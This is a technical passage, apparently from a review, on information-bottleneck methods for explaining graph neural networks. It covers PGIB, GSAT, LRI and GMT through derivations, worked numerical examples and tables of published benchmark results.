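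The derivation splits the prediction term to bring in the prototypes, G_p:

I(Y;G_S) = I(Y;G_S,G_p) − I(Y;G_p|G_S)

Splitting I(Y;G_p|G_S) again produces a term that would remove information about the label from the prototypes. Seo and colleagues leave it out because it would make the prototypes less interpretable. This is sensible, but the loss no longer follows from the bottleneck. The final layer also receives the subgraph's representation directly, so predictions can bypass the prototypes. They keep SIB's connectivity loss with a weight of 5 and give the compression term a weight of 0.0001. Some compression still seems to help, because accuracy on PROTEINS fell both when they set the compression weight to zero and when they made it large.

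With GIN as the encoder in every model, they measured these accuracies, in per cent, for PGIB's better variant:

| Data set | GIN alone | SIB | VGIB | PGIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 80.5 | 79.0 | 81.0 | 85.5 |
| PROTEINS | 70.3 | 75.3 | 73.7 | 77.5 |
| NCI1 | 75.0 | 64.7 | 63.8 | 78.3 |
| DD | 72.0 | 72.6 | 72.8 | 73.7 |

On NCI1, a set of molecules absent from the original SIB experiments, SIB and VGIB scored more than ten points lower than the plain network, an exception to the steady gains elsewhere. These results come from a competitor's runs, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap, but selecting a subgraph can clearly lower performance on some data sets.

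Seo and colleagues also tested the explanations by giving the classifier only the highest-scoring half of each molecule. On the human-liver task, accuracy fell by 54 percentage points with PGIB's explanations, 58 with VGIB's, 62 with GNNExplainer's and 64 with SIB's. Even PGIB's smaller fall leaves an accuracy of at most 46% on a binary task, where random guessing would average 50%. No method's subgraphs were enough for the classifier to reproduce its predictions. The classifier had to handle fragments unlike whole molecules, which may account for much of the fall.

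PGIB's prototypes have not proved to be good descriptions of a class. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* masked the prototypes that PGIB weighted most heavily and found that the predictions changed very little. It also reports that the tree search makes training slow, and proposes a model without it that trains up to 12.76 times faster.

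### Later uses of the subgraph bottleneck

Newer work mostly keeps the objective and changes how the model restricts information. *Graph Learning* (2025), a survey, groups VGIB, PGIB and GSAT in one family on this basis. Biomedical researchers have applied the idea to graphs whose relevant part is unknown and worth finding. *BrainIB++* (2025) looks for the connections in brain networks that mark schizophrenia. *Interpretable High-order Knowledge Graph Neural Network for Predicting Synthetic Lethality* (2025) uses the objective on the graph around a pair of genes to predict whether losing both would kill a cancer cell.

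The size limit remains in use alongside the information limit. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) defines the task as maximising I(G_S;Y) with a cap on either I(G_S;G) or the size of G_S.

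## Graph stochastic attention (GSAT)

GSAT limits the information in a subgraph by dropping edges at random while the model trains. Each edge has a learned probability of staying, and training raises that probability for the edges the prediction needs. Edges whose probability ends up close to 1 form the explanation. Like SIB, GSAT is a self-explainable model trained to maximise I(G_S;Y) − β I(G_S;G). SIB always selects the same subgraph from a given graph and needs an extra network to estimate the compression term, I(G_S;G). Because GSAT's selection is random, a short formula can bound that term from above.

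### The two bounds

Miao and colleagues use the same lower bound as SIB for the prediction term, H(Y) + E[log q(Y|G_S)], where q is the predictor's estimate. Training therefore minimises the cross-entropy.

The compression term is by definition

I(G_S;G) = E[log P(G_S|G) / P(G_S)]

The extractor supplies P(G_S|G), the probability of drawing a subgraph from a given graph. The difficulty is P(G_S), the overall frequency of that subgraph, which would take a sum over every graph in the population. Putting a freely chosen reference distribution Q in its place gives

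I(G_S;G) = E[KL(P(G_S|G)‖Q(G_S))] − KL(P(G_S)‖Q(G_S))

A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the last term gives an upper bound, whereas SIB minimises a lower bound. The upper bound holds for any Q. GSAT uses a simple Q, a random graph that joins each pair of nodes with the same probability r.

A single-edge example shows the size of the gap. Suppose the extractor always keeps the edge in half of the graphs and keeps it 70% of the time in the other half, for an overall rate of 85%. Whether the edge is kept then provides 0.117 nats of information about which half the graph belongs to. With r = 0.7, the bound is 0.178 nats. The difference of 0.061 nats is the divergence of the actual 85/15 split from the reference 70/30 split.

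On real graphs the bound is far looser. The reference distribution also puts edges between nodes that the input graph does not join, and each such pair adds log[1/(1 − r)], or 1.204 nats at r = 0.7. A molecule with 25 atoms and 27 bonds has 273 unjoined pairs, which add 329 nats. Yet in a data set of 4,337 molecules, a subgraph can hold at most 8.4 nats of information about which molecule it came from. The added terms are constants, so they don't affect training, where the bound acts as a penalty on each edge, but they make it too loose to measure I(G_S;G).

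Q describes only edges, so the predictor receives every node's features no matter which edges GSAT drops. If GSAT dropped every bond in nitroethane, the predictor would still receive the features of its two carbons, one nitrogen and two oxygens.

### One training pass

The extractor and the predictor share one GNN and differ only in their last layers. A training pass goes as follows:

1. The GNN runs on the whole graph and gives each node a representation.
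2. For each edge, a small network takes the representations of its two end nodes and outputs a probability p.
3. The model draws each edge with its probability p, independently of the others. (The draws use the Gumbel-softmax relaxation at temperature 1, so they are fractional.)
4. The same GNN runs again on the sampled graph, and the final layer predicts the label.
5. Gradient descent updates everything to lower the cross-entropy plus β times the penalty.

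The penalty is the part of the bound that training can change:

Σ over edges of p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − r)]

Suppose the extractor gives nitroethane's two nitrogen–oxygen bonds a probability of 0.95 each, the carbon–nitrogen bond 0.75 and the carbon–carbon bond 0.70. Both nitrogen–oxygen bonds survive together in 90% of draws. With r = 0.7, the four penalties are 0.201, 0.201, 0.006 and 0, which sum to 0.407 nats. Miao and colleagues set β to one divided by the number of edges, so the penalties add 0.102 to the loss.

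SIB's predictor sums node representations that the GNN computed on the intact graph, so information from outside the selected subgraph can leak into the prediction. GSAT's second run of the GNN prevents this leak because no messages pass along dropped edges.

For molecules and for MNIST-75sp, Miao and colleagues score nodes instead of edges. The model samples which nodes to keep, and it keeps an edge only if it keeps both endpoints. Dropping the nitrogen of nitroethane, for example, removes three bonds. This partly relaxes the assumption that edges are independent, since bonds that share an atom tend to be kept or dropped together.

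### What the penalty charges for

The table gives the cost of a single edge, in nats, for three choices of r.

| Probability p of keeping the edge | r = 0.7 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.087 | 0 | 0.511 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.082 | 1.033 |
| 0.9 | 0.116 | 0.368 | 1.758 |
| 1 | 0.357 | 0.693 | 2.303 |

GSAT penalizes certainty about whether to keep or drop an edge, and at r = 0.7 the penalty for certainly dropping it is more than three times the penalty for certainly keeping it. GSAT therefore does not favor sparse subgraphs in the way that GNNExplainer and PGExplainer do, where an unneeded edge ends near zero. In GSAT, an edge that makes no difference to the prediction settles at 0.7 and appears in 70% of the sampled graphs.

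Marking all six edges of a house motif as certain incurs a penalty of 6 × 0.357 = 2.14 nats before weighting by β. In a task with two equally common classes, a model that guesses has a cross-entropy of 0.693 nats, so perfect predictions can reduce the loss by at most that amount. At β = 1, the penalty for the house would exceed this reduction. In a graph of 30 edges, Miao and colleagues' setting of β = 1/30 lowers the penalty to 0.071 nats, and in a graph of 300 edges it would be 0.007 nats.

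A little calculus shows where each edge ends up. With hard draws, the average cross-entropy changes linearly with p. Let Δ be the average loss without the edge minus the average loss with it. The total loss is then lowest when

log[p/(1 − p)] = log[r/(1 − r)] + Δ/β

The edge starts from the log-odds of r and moves up or down according to how useful it is. For r = 0.7 and 30 edges:

| Effect of the edge on the loss (nats) | Final p |
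|---|---|
| Lowers it by 0.1 | 0.98 |
| Lowers it by 0.01 | 0.76 |
| None | 0.70 |
| Raises it by 0.1 | 0.10 |

This is only a guide, because one network scores all edges in all graphs and cannot set each p freely. But it suggests an advantage over GNNExplainer, which gives mask values near zero both to irrelevant edges and to evidence against the prediction. In GSAT, misleading edges should fall below r, while irrelevant edges should stay at r.

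GSAT removes the pressure to delete edges, but it still favours small explanations. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) analyse the idealised case in which every edge score is either r or 1, so the penalty is the number of marked edges times log(1/r). They prove that a model with perfect accuracy reaches the lowest loss exactly when it marks the smallest subgraph that preserves the label. Suppose the roof triangle is enough to distinguish a house from a five-node cycle. The penalty is 1.07 nats for marking the roof and 2.14 for marking the whole house, so the best solution marks only the roof, which contains half of the house's edges.

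### The choice of r

The parameter r controls how much of an unmarked pattern, one whose edges all have probability r, survives sampling. An unmarked six-edge motif survives intact in 53% of draws at r = 0.9, 12% at r = 0.7 and 1.6% at r = 0.5. If r is too high, the model can often use the motif without marking it, and if r is too low, the motif almost never appears intact for the model to learn from. Setting r to 0.7 does not limit the explanation to 70% of the graph, because the edges that stay at 0.7 are the background.

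Miao and colleagues got their best results with r between 0.5 and 0.9. Results were often worse or more variable as r approached 0. They used 0.5 for BA-2Motifs and Mutag and 0.7 for the other datasets. They started training at r = 0.9 and lowered r by 0.1 every ten epochs until it reached the chosen value, so the model first learned on nearly complete graphs.

They also tried replacing the information penalty with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to p and is the usual way to get sparse masks. On Spurious-Motif the information penalty gave consistently better interpretation, even though they searched L1 weights from 0.00001 to 1. This is likely because the L1 penalty has the same slope for every edge at every p, which can remove a motif whose edges matter only together. The information penalty has zero slope at p = r, so even a small benefit from an edge raises its p. At r = 0.7, the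 other five edges of a six-edge motif are all present in 17% of draws, often enough for the benefit to show.

GSAT does not determine how many edges to show the user. Miao and colleagues suggest ranking the edges by p and showing the top ones, within a budget if one is needed, which can reintroduce the size limit they removed from training. For their figures, they rescale each graph's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. This can mislead, because a molecule with scores between 0.69 and 0.71, where no edge stands out as important, would show the same contrast as one with scores between 0.7 and 1. *TopInG* (2025), a later self-explainable method, separates its edge scores widely enough to display them without rescaling.

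### Agreement with annotated explanations

Miao and colleagues compared interpretation AUCs with GIN as the network in every method. These are averages in per cent, with standard deviations:

| Method | BA-2Motifs | Mutag | MNIST-75sp |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 67.4 ± 3.3 | 62.0 ± 5.5 | 59.0 ± 2.0 |
| PGExplainer | 84.6 ± 9.1 | 60.9 ± 17.1 | 69.3 ± 4.3 |
| GraphMask | 92.5 ± 8.1 | 62.2 ± 9.0 | 73.1 ± 6.4 |
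| SIB | 86.1 ± 28.4 | 91.0 ± 6.6 | 51.2 ± 5.1 |
| GSAT | 98.7 ± 0.6 | 99.6 ± 0.5 | 83.4 ± 1.0 |

GSAT has the highest average on all three sets and by far the smallest spread. The gap to SIB is widest on MNIST-75sp, where SIB is at chance. Explanations in that set vary in size, which GSAT was designed to handle. The near-perfect score on BA-2Motifs shows that GSAT ranks almost the whole motif above the base graph, so in practice it highlights more than the smallest sufficient subgraph.

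The comparison put SIB at a disadvantage that the averages don't show. Miao and colleagues ran the other methods with ten random seeds but SIB with only five, because it was so slow. Training for 100 epochs on MolHIV, a set of molecules, took about 150 hours with SIB, against 15 minutes with GSAT. For the same reason, they tried only three values for the weight of SIB's compression term. SIB's average on BA-2Motifs is about what four nearly perfect runs and one at 35% would give, so it may usually work there and occasionally fail badly.

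The post-hoc methods also scored lower here than in earlier work, since each run explained a freshly trained model instead of a selected one. The paper that introduced PGExplainer reports 92.6% on BA-2Motifs and 87.3% on Mutag for its method, both still below GSAT's scores. A weakness of the Mutag result is that the models had trained on most of the molecules used to test the explanations. Miao and colleagues split all the molecules into 80% for training and 20% for validation, then scored the explanations on the annotated mutagenic ones.

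GSAT did less well in an independent rerun. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, retrained it from its published code with their own GIN settings and five seeds. They scored nodes instead of edges and got an AUC of 80% on a regenerated BA-2Motifs and 86% on a smaller, sparser version of MNIST-75sp. Integrated Gradients, applied to an ordinary GIN, reached 89% and 92%. Their own competing method, a GNN whose predictions split exactly into contributions from each node, scored 96% and 99%. They also could not reproduce GSAT's published prediction scores. The changes in data and scoring rule out a direct comparison with the earlier figure of 98.7%, but GSAT's lead over simple gradient methods evidently depends on the set-up. GSAT was still fast, taking 0.44 milliseconds per explanation on BA-2Motifs, against 291 for GNNExplainer.

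### Removing the randomness or the penalty

Miao and colleagues tested which component matters by removing the penalty (β = 0), the random draws (using p itself as the edge weight), or both. The table shows interpretation AUC on Spurious-Motif, in per cent.

| Version | GIN, b = 0.5 | GIN, b = 0.9 | PNA, b = 0.5 | PNA, b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GSAT | 79.8 ± 4.0 | 72.0 ± 4.4 | 83.3 ± 2.2 | 88.7 ± 2.4 |
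| No penalty | 66.0 ± 11.0 | 66.3 ± 6.8 | 82.0 ± 6.4 | 80.5 ± 5.0 |
| No randomness | 59.6 ± 5.3 | 55.3 ± 7.5 | 79.7 ± 3.9 | 80.2 ± 3.8 |
| Neither | 63.4 ± 12.3 | 66.2 ± 7.8 | 78.7 ± 10.8 | 79.9 ± 13.1 |

With GIN, using the penalty without randomness does worse than using neither, which fits the theory. A fixed weight of 0.7 doesn't block any information, because the network can learn to scale the message back up. The penalty then only draws all the weights towards 0.7 and erases the contrast between edges. With randomness, an edge at 0.7 is missing from 30% of the samples. The network can't undo that, so it does better when the important edges are always kept.

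Without the penalty, training can remove the randomness by raising every edge's probability p of being kept towards 1, because dropping edges hurts predictions.

The ablation is less convincing with PNA. At b = 0.5 all four versions are within five points of each other. The full method's clearest benefit there is consistency, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points against 10.8 for the version with neither ingredient. Even for GIN, the size of the effect is uncertain, since the spread without the penalty is 11 points. (The main comparison lists 78.5% for the full method at b = 0.5, so the figure of 79.8% seems to come from a separate set of runs.)

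### Starting from a trained network

GSAT can also start from a GNN already trained on whole graphs. The extractor and the predictor both inherit its weights, and training continues with the GSAT objective. This changes the weights, so the resulting subgraphs explain the new model. Explaining the original network's predictions still requires a post-hoc explainer.

| Network and start | BA-2Motifs | Mutag | MNIST-75sp | Spurious-Motif, b = 0.5 | Spurious-Motif, b = 0.9 |
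|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN, from scratch | 98.7 | 99.6 | 83.4 | 78.5 | 72.0 |
| GIN, pre-trained | 97.4 | 97.8 | 83.7 | 85.6 | 83.6 |
| PNA, from scratch | 93.8 | 99.1 | 84.7 | 83.3 | 88.7 |
| PNA, pre-trained | 89.0 | 96.2 | 88.5 | 90.6 | 89.5 |

Starting from a pre-trained GNN raised interpretation AUC on every version of Spurious-Motif, by up to 11.6 points, and lowered it slightly on the two easier sets. With GIN, GSAT has a clear lead only when it starts from a pre-trained model. Trained from scratch, it scores 72.0% at b = 0.9, no better than PGExplainer's 72.3%. This may be because an untrained extractor assigns arbitrary scores, and the predictor starts adapting to them before they become informative. A pre-trained GNN already has representations that distinguish a motif from its base.

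### Prediction on molecules

Chemists would be reluctant to use an explainable model if it predicted worse. Miao and colleagues tested GSAT's predictions on six sets of molecules without annotated explanations. In MolHIV, for example, the task is to predict whether a molecule stops HIV from replicating. The scores here are classification AUCs, in per cent, so they measure the predictions and not the subgraphs. All the models use PNA.

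| Data set | PNA alone | GSAT, from scratch | GSAT, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolHIV | 78.9 ± 1.0 | 80.2 ± 0.7 | 80.7 ± 1.0 |
| MolBACE | 73.5 ± 3.0 | 77.4 ± 2.4 | 73.6 ± 1.6 |
| MolBBBP | 67.2 ± 1.3 | 69.2 ± 1.1 | 66.3 ± 0.8 |
| MolClinTox | 86.7 ± 2.3 | 87.8 ± 2.4 | 89.3 ± 1.7 |
| MolTox21 | 75.1 ± 0.6 | 75.0 ± 0.7 | 75.7 ± 0.5 |
| MolSIDER | 56.5 ± 1.9 | 57.6 ± 1.2 | 59.2 ± 1.0 |

Each version of GSAT beats plain PNA on five of the six datasets, mostly by one or two points. The 80.7% on MolHIV was the best result on the public leaderboard in 2022 among models without hand-designed chemical features. With GIN, GSAT brought no gain, scoring 76.5% on MolHIV against 76.7% for the plain network. It is safe to conclude that GSAT provides explanations on molecules with little or no loss of accuracy. The improvements with PNA may not come from finding the right functional groups, because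 randomly dropping parts of the input is a common way to reduce overfitting in any network.

### Point clouds: learnable randomness injection

Many scientific measurements are sets of points in space with no edges given, such as the marks that particles leave in a detector. *Interpretable Geometric Deep Learning via Learnable Randomness Injection* (Miao, Luo and colleagues, 2022) extends GSAT to such data with a method called LRI. A point can matter because it is present or because of its exact location, and LRI has a version for each case.

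LRI-Bernoulli is similar to GSAT. It keeps each point with a learned probability, removes the other points along with their connections, and penalises that probability for departing from a reference value of 0.5 or 0.7.

LRI-Gaussian keeps every point and adds random noise to its position. The model learns a 3-by-3 covariance matrix for each point, which sets the size of the noise in each direction, and the penalty is the KL divergence from noise of a fixed size. Points whose positions matter end up with little noise. The network normally works on a graph that connects each point to its nearest neighbours. Because the original graph would reveal the original positions, LRI rebuilds it from the moved points. It also gives nearer neighbours larger weights, which lets gradients pass through the rebuilt graph. Without this step, interpretation performance fell by up to 49% on one data set.

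The evaluation used four new data sets and five baselines, among them versions of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. To keep it realistic, the team tuned every method on prediction performance alone, since a scientist with a new problem has no annotations to tune on. These are the interpretation AUCs with DGCNN, one of three networks tested:

| Data set | What the model predicts | Best baseline | LRI-Bernoulli | LRI-Gaussian |
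|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActsTrack | Whether a Z boson decayed into two muons | 88.2 | 90.3 | 95.5 |
| Tau3Mu | Whether a tau particle decayed into three muons | 80.8 | 77.9 | 81.4 |
| SynMol | Whether a molecule has two given functional groups | 82.0 | 96.0 | 99.0 |
| PLBind | Whether a small molecule binds tightly to a protein | 53.8 | 55.5 | 51.8 |

On PLBind, every method has an AUC near chance, but 68% of the 20 amino acids that LRI-Bernoulli scored highest were in the protein's binding site, compared with 45% for a random choice. Miao and colleagues infer that only part of the site determines how tightly the molecule binds. If so, the annotation is too broad, and a correct explanation would get a poor AUC.

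The learned noise also indicates the direction of each particle's motion. Moving a detector mark along the particle's path changes the prediction less than moving it sideways, so the noise should stretch along the path. In ActsTrack, the noise's longest direction was on average 5.1 to 7.9 degrees from the particle's true velocity, depending on the magnetic field. Directions computed from gradients were off by 19 to 39 degrees, and random ones would be off by 45. This is stronger evidence than a high AUC, because the training labels record only whether the decay took place.

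LRI also performed better on data unlike its training data. After training on collisions with 10 particle tracks, the ordinary network had a classification AUC of 86.0% on collisions with 50 tracks. Both versions of LRI reached about 90%.

### Recent work on GSAT

Other models use GSAT's loss with few changes. Azzolin and colleagues list it as the shared training objective of GSAT, LRI and GMT. GMT is a successor that changes how the predictor uses the edge scores. *ST-TGExplainer* (2026) applies the loss to temporal graphs, whose edges have timestamps, with the same independent draws and a fixed rate r for every edge.

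Other researchers keep the trained model and try to correct its scores. An explanation can change when the model runs again on the graph it has masked. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) use GSAT as their example of a model that limits information, and lower each edge's score in proportion to how much it changed between the two runs. The correction needs no training and adds about 4–6% to the computation.

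*Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* also runs the extractor repeatedly, but multiplies each edge's new score by its old one. An edge scored near 1 stays there, while an edge scored 0.7 twice drops to 0.49. With GIN on Spurious-Motif, this raised GSAT's interpretation AUC from 78.5% to 80.3% at b = 0.5, and from 72.0% to 80.5% at b = 0.9. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which squaring them would not change, so the gain must come from edges that the extractor scores differently once background edges have lower weights. Training for ten more epochs, with a loss that keeps successive masks similar, raised the AUC to 84.4% at b = 0.5 but made no difference at b = 0.9. The comparison omits GSAT with a pre-trained GIN, which had reached 85.6% at b = 0.5 and 83.6% at b = 0.9 in a single pass.

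## Soft masks compared with sampled subgraphs

The model can turn GSAT's edge probabilities into a prediction in two ways. It can run once on a soft graph, with the probabilities as edge weights, or it can draw many real subgraphs, run on each and average the outputs. GNNExplainer's derivation replaces the average with the soft-graph prediction, citing Jensen's inequality, but the two can be quite different.

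### A unit that needs two edges

Suppose a unit inside a network computes ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1), where a₁ and a₂ are the weights of two edges and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. On a real subgraph, the unit outputs 1 if both edges are present and 0 otherwise. If each edge stays independently with probability 0.5, both are present in a quarter of the draws, and the average output is 0.25. On the soft graph, both weights are 0.5, so the unit outputs ReLU(0.5 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.

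| Probability of each edge | Average over sampled graphs | Soft graph |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gap between the soft output and the sampled average closes when the probabilities reach 0 or 1, because then there is only one subgraph to draw. Between those extremes, their slopes also differ. Raising one edge's probability raises the sampled average as long as the other edge is sometimes present. The soft output doesn't change while the two probabilities add up to less than 1, so its gradient gives no signal that the pair is useful. The same happens with a house detector, ReLU(a₁ + … + a₆ − 5). With all six edges at 0.7, where GSAT usually leaves background edges, the soft output is 0, although the house is intact in 12% of draws.

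The output on the soft graph can also be higher than the average over sampled graphs. A unit that needs only one of the two edges, 1 − ReLU(1 − a₁ − a₂), averages 0.75 over sampled graphs when each edge is kept with probability 0.5, but gives 1 on the soft graph.

### The multilinear extension

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, made this gap the centre of a theory of self-explainable models. Let f(G_S) be the predictor's output on a real subgraph, and let p_e be the probability of keeping edge e, independently of the others. The multilinear extension of f is its expected output:

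F(p; G) = Σ f(G_S) × Π p_e × Π (1 − p_e)

The sum runs over all subgraphs of G, one product over the edges in G_S, and the other over the edges left out. For the pair detector, F reduces to p₁p₂. "Multilinear" means that F changes linearly with each probability when the others stay fixed. The slope is the average output with the edge minus the average output without it, which is a sensible definition of the edge's contribution. Computing F exactly takes 2^m runs for a graph with m edges.

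The case for this target follows from the definition of such models, in which the extractor draws a subgraph G_S and the predictor labels it. The probability of a label given the whole graph is therefore P(Y|G) = Σ P(Y|G_S) P(G_S|G), which is the multilinear extension of the predictor's output. Chen and colleagues argue that if the model computes something else, the extractor learns from a biased signal and its edge probabilities no longer correspond to the prediction they are supposed to explain.

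Their loss differs slightly from GSAT's, though. They take the logarithm of the average prediction, whereas GSAT's bound averages the logarithms. If half of the draws give the correct label a probability of 0.99 and the other half 0.5, the average prediction is 0.745 and its loss is 0.29 nats, while the average of the separate losses is 0.35. Their loss only requires the subgraphs to predict well jointly, rather than each by itself as GSAT's does, and it bounds I(G;Y) instead of I(G_S;Y). So the expected output is a natural target, but the information bottleneck doesn't require it.

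### When a single pass gives the right average

A single pass on the soft graph gives the exact average if the output is linear in the edge weights. A network with one message-passing layer, no ReLU and a linear pooling step meets this condition. Removing the ReLUs from a deeper network isn't enough, because later layers multiply edge weights together.

Two atoms are joined by a bond of weight a, and at each layer of the network each atom adds its neighbour's vector, multiplied by a, to its own. After two layers, an atom's vector includes its own starting vector multiplied by 1 + a², where the a² comes from the part that travelled across the bond and back. If the bond is sampled, a is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so a² equals a and the average over draws is 1 + p. A soft mask sets a to p, which gives 1 + p². At p = 0.5, the sampled average is 1.5 and the soft mask gives 1.25.

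Chen and colleagues state as a general result that a linear network with more than one layer cannot match the expected output. Their proof misidentifies the source of the error because it raises each entry of the adjacency matrix to a power instead of raising the matrix itself to that power. A message that crosses two different edges has weight p₁p₂ both under the soft mask and on average over sampled subgraphs, because the edges are drawn independently. The weights differ only when a message uses the same edge twice. Some messages always do this in ordinary undirected graphs, so the conclusion mostly holds.

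The final softmax or sigmoid, which turns scores into probabilities, is also non-linear, so the average probability can differ from the probability at the average score. With a sigmoid, if an edge raises the score from 0 to 4 and is present half the time, the average probability is 0.74, but the probability at the average score of 2 is 0.88.

In measurements on BA-2Motifs and Mutag, GSAT's gap grew as depth increased from one to five layers, for both a linear network and GIN. The theory simplifies GSAT by treating it as a model that always runs on the probabilities themselves, but during training GSAT draws random fractional weights. At p = 0.5 and temperature 1, these weights are uniform between 0 and 1, and the pair detector's average over them is 0.17, which is closer to the correct 0.25 than to the soft graph's 0.

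### GMT-lin and GMT-sam

Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called the graph multilinear network (GMT), which has two versions. GMT-lin applies the edge weights in only one layer, so no weight can multiply itself, and it requires the same amount of computation as GSAT. The researchers tried weighting the first layer, weighting the last, and weighting each layer in turn and averaging the outputs. Weighting the first layer worked best, but they don't know why.

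To stay linear, GMT-lin leaves some layers unweighted, so messages in those layers cross every edge at full strength, even edges with a probability near zero. GSAT prevented this leak by weighting the edges in every layer of its second run. GMT-lin was also not fully linear in the experiments, because they used GIN and PNA with their ReLUs intact.

GMT-sam estimates the expected output directly:

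1. The extractor assigns a probability to each edge.
2. The model draws t hard subgraphs, with the Gumbel-softmax and straight-through estimators supplying gradients.
3. The predictor runs on each of them.
4. The model averages the t outputs and computes the loss from the average.

For the pair detector at p = 0.5, the typical error of the estimate is 0.14 with 10 draws and 0.04 with 100. The number of draws needed for a given precision doesn't depend on the size of the graph, which makes the method feasible, but it is still slower than GSAT. With 100 draws, one pass through the BA-2Motifs training data took 6.3 seconds with GIN and 17.0 seconds with PNA, compared with 0.7 and 1.0 seconds for GSAT. On MNIST-75sp with GIN, a pass took 137 seconds, compared with 41 for GSAT.

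Using more draws per training step can make the explanation worse. GSAT's penalty is zero when every edge has probability r, and Chen and colleagues found that GMT-sam could drift into this state, where no edge stands out. This may happen because their algorithm averages raw class scores rather than probabilities. If the predictor gives an intact house a score of 50, the average can be about 6 even when the house survives in only 12% of draws. With one draw per step, the house is usually broken, so training pushes the extractor to mark it. With 100 draws, the house almost always survives in at least one, and that pressure disappears. Chen and colleagues' countermeasures include starting with r at 1, strengthening the penalty, and using a single draw early in training, though GMT-sam worked without them on most data sets.

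### The separately trained predictor

To avoid sampling at test time, GMT-sam adds another training stage. It freezes the extractor, discards the sampling predictor and trains a new one that makes a single pass over weighted edges. The finished GMT-sam therefore predicts from a soft graph, despite the theoretical objection to doing so. It uses the expected output to train the extractor, but not to make the final prediction.

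Chen and colleagues tried nine variants of this stage and chose among them by validation performance. The variants matter a great deal for accuracy. These are test accuracies on Spurious-Motif with GIN, in per cent, where guessing gives 33%:

| Predictor | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 47.5 | 43.6 | 45.4 |
| GSAT, retrained | 46.5 | 45.1 | 47.8 |
| GMT-sam, original sampling predictor | 46.9 | 48.8 | 46.8 |
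| GMT-sam, retrained on plain soft weights | 47.7 | 44.1 | 40.7 |
| GMT-sam, retrained with the lowest weights set to 0 | 60.1 | 54.3 | 55.8 |

The last row is the main result. The two rows above it are close to GSAT, so most of the gain in accuracy appears only once the predictor stops receiving the low-scoring edges. This is some evidence that the extractor scores edges well, since deleting those edges would lower accuracy if they included the motif. But the paper doesn't report whether the retrained GSAT used the same cut-off, and without that comparison it is hard to attribute the improvement to the sampling.

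### Counterfactual fidelity

Chen and colleagues proposed counterfactual fidelity to measure faithfulness without annotated explanations. A model has counterfactual fidelity ε if its predictions for any two graphs differ by at least εδ whenever the graphs' true label distributions differ by at least δ. A model that gives nearly the same prediction for graphs with different labels therefore scores low.

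Nobody can check every pair of graphs, so the practical version perturbs the mask instead. It draws random edge scores with the same mean and standard deviation as the extractor's raw scores, turns them into a new mask and runs the predictor again. The metric is the average total variation distance between the old and new predictions. For example, a change from 90/10 to 60/40 is a distance of 0.3. Higher is better, on the reasoning that a prediction that depends on the selected subgraph should change when the selection does.

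On BA-2Motifs and Mutag, GMT-sam with 10 or 100 draws scored two to three times as high as GSAT, and up to ten times as high when the distance was KL divergence or a symmetric variant of it. On node classification, the differences were mostly small, such as 2.77 for GSAT and 2.81 for GMT-sam on PubMed. The largest difference was 8.7 against 18.2 on a network of physics co-authors, with a standard deviation of 11.3.

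The practical score depends on how spread out the edge scores are. If all raw scores are equal, the random mask is identical to the original and the fidelity is zero, whatever the predictor does. A model with widely spread scores receives larger perturbations, so its predictions can change more. This could explain part of GSAT's deficit.

The link between counterfactual fidelity and the theory is also weaker than it looks. Chen and colleagues prove that a model has high counterfactual fidelity if its predictions are close to the true label distribution, but sampling guarantees only that a prediction is close to the model's own expected output. For example, a predictor that always assigns each of two classes a probability of 50% matches its expected output exactly but has zero fidelity.

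### Results against GSAT

The 2024 experiments compared interpretation AUCs over ten random seeds. These are the averages, in per cent:

| Test set | GSAT, GIN | GMT-lin, GIN | GMT-sam, GIN | GSAT, PNA | GMT-lin, PNA | GMT-sam, PNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 98.9 | 98.4 | 99.6 | 89.4 | 95.8 | 99.6 |
| Mutag | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| MNIST-75sp | 80.5 | 83.0 | 86.5 | 85.7 | 85.0 | 87.3 |
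| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.5 | 74.5 | 76.1 | 85.5 | 79.8 | 80.2 | 88.3 |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.7 | 73.0 | 76.5 | 84.7 | 79.8 | 84.7 | 86.6 |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.9 | 65.3 | 80.6 | 73.5 | 80.7 | 85.1 | 85.3 |

GMT-sam beats GSAT in every row. With PNA, it also predicted more accurately on Spurious-Motif, scoring 72.0% against GSAT's 68.4% at the lowest b, then 69.7% against 67.8%, and 67.9% against 51.5% at the highest. The gains in prediction were slight elsewhere. On MolHIV with GIN, for example, GMT-sam had a classification AUC of 77.2%, compared with 76.1% for GSAT.

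The size of GMT-sam's advantage over GSAT depends on which GSAT results are used. The GSAT figures here come from a rerun, and on Spurious-Motif they are lower than the original ones. With GIN, using the original figures reduces GMT-sam's lead from 11 points to 7 at b = 0.5, and from 8 to 1.5 at b = 0.9. With PNA at b = 0.9, Miao and colleagues reported 88.7% for GSAT, which is higher than the result for either version of GMT. Their pre-trained GSAT with GIN matched GMT-sam at b = 0.5 and scored ten points higher at b = 0.9.

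Tuning may explain some of the rest. Chen and colleagues ran GSAT with its recommended settings, but for GMT they searched over the penalty weight, the number of draws, the warm-up and r. They also computed GSAT's penalty as defined in its paper, which differs from the form in the released code, but they found that the two perform about equally well.

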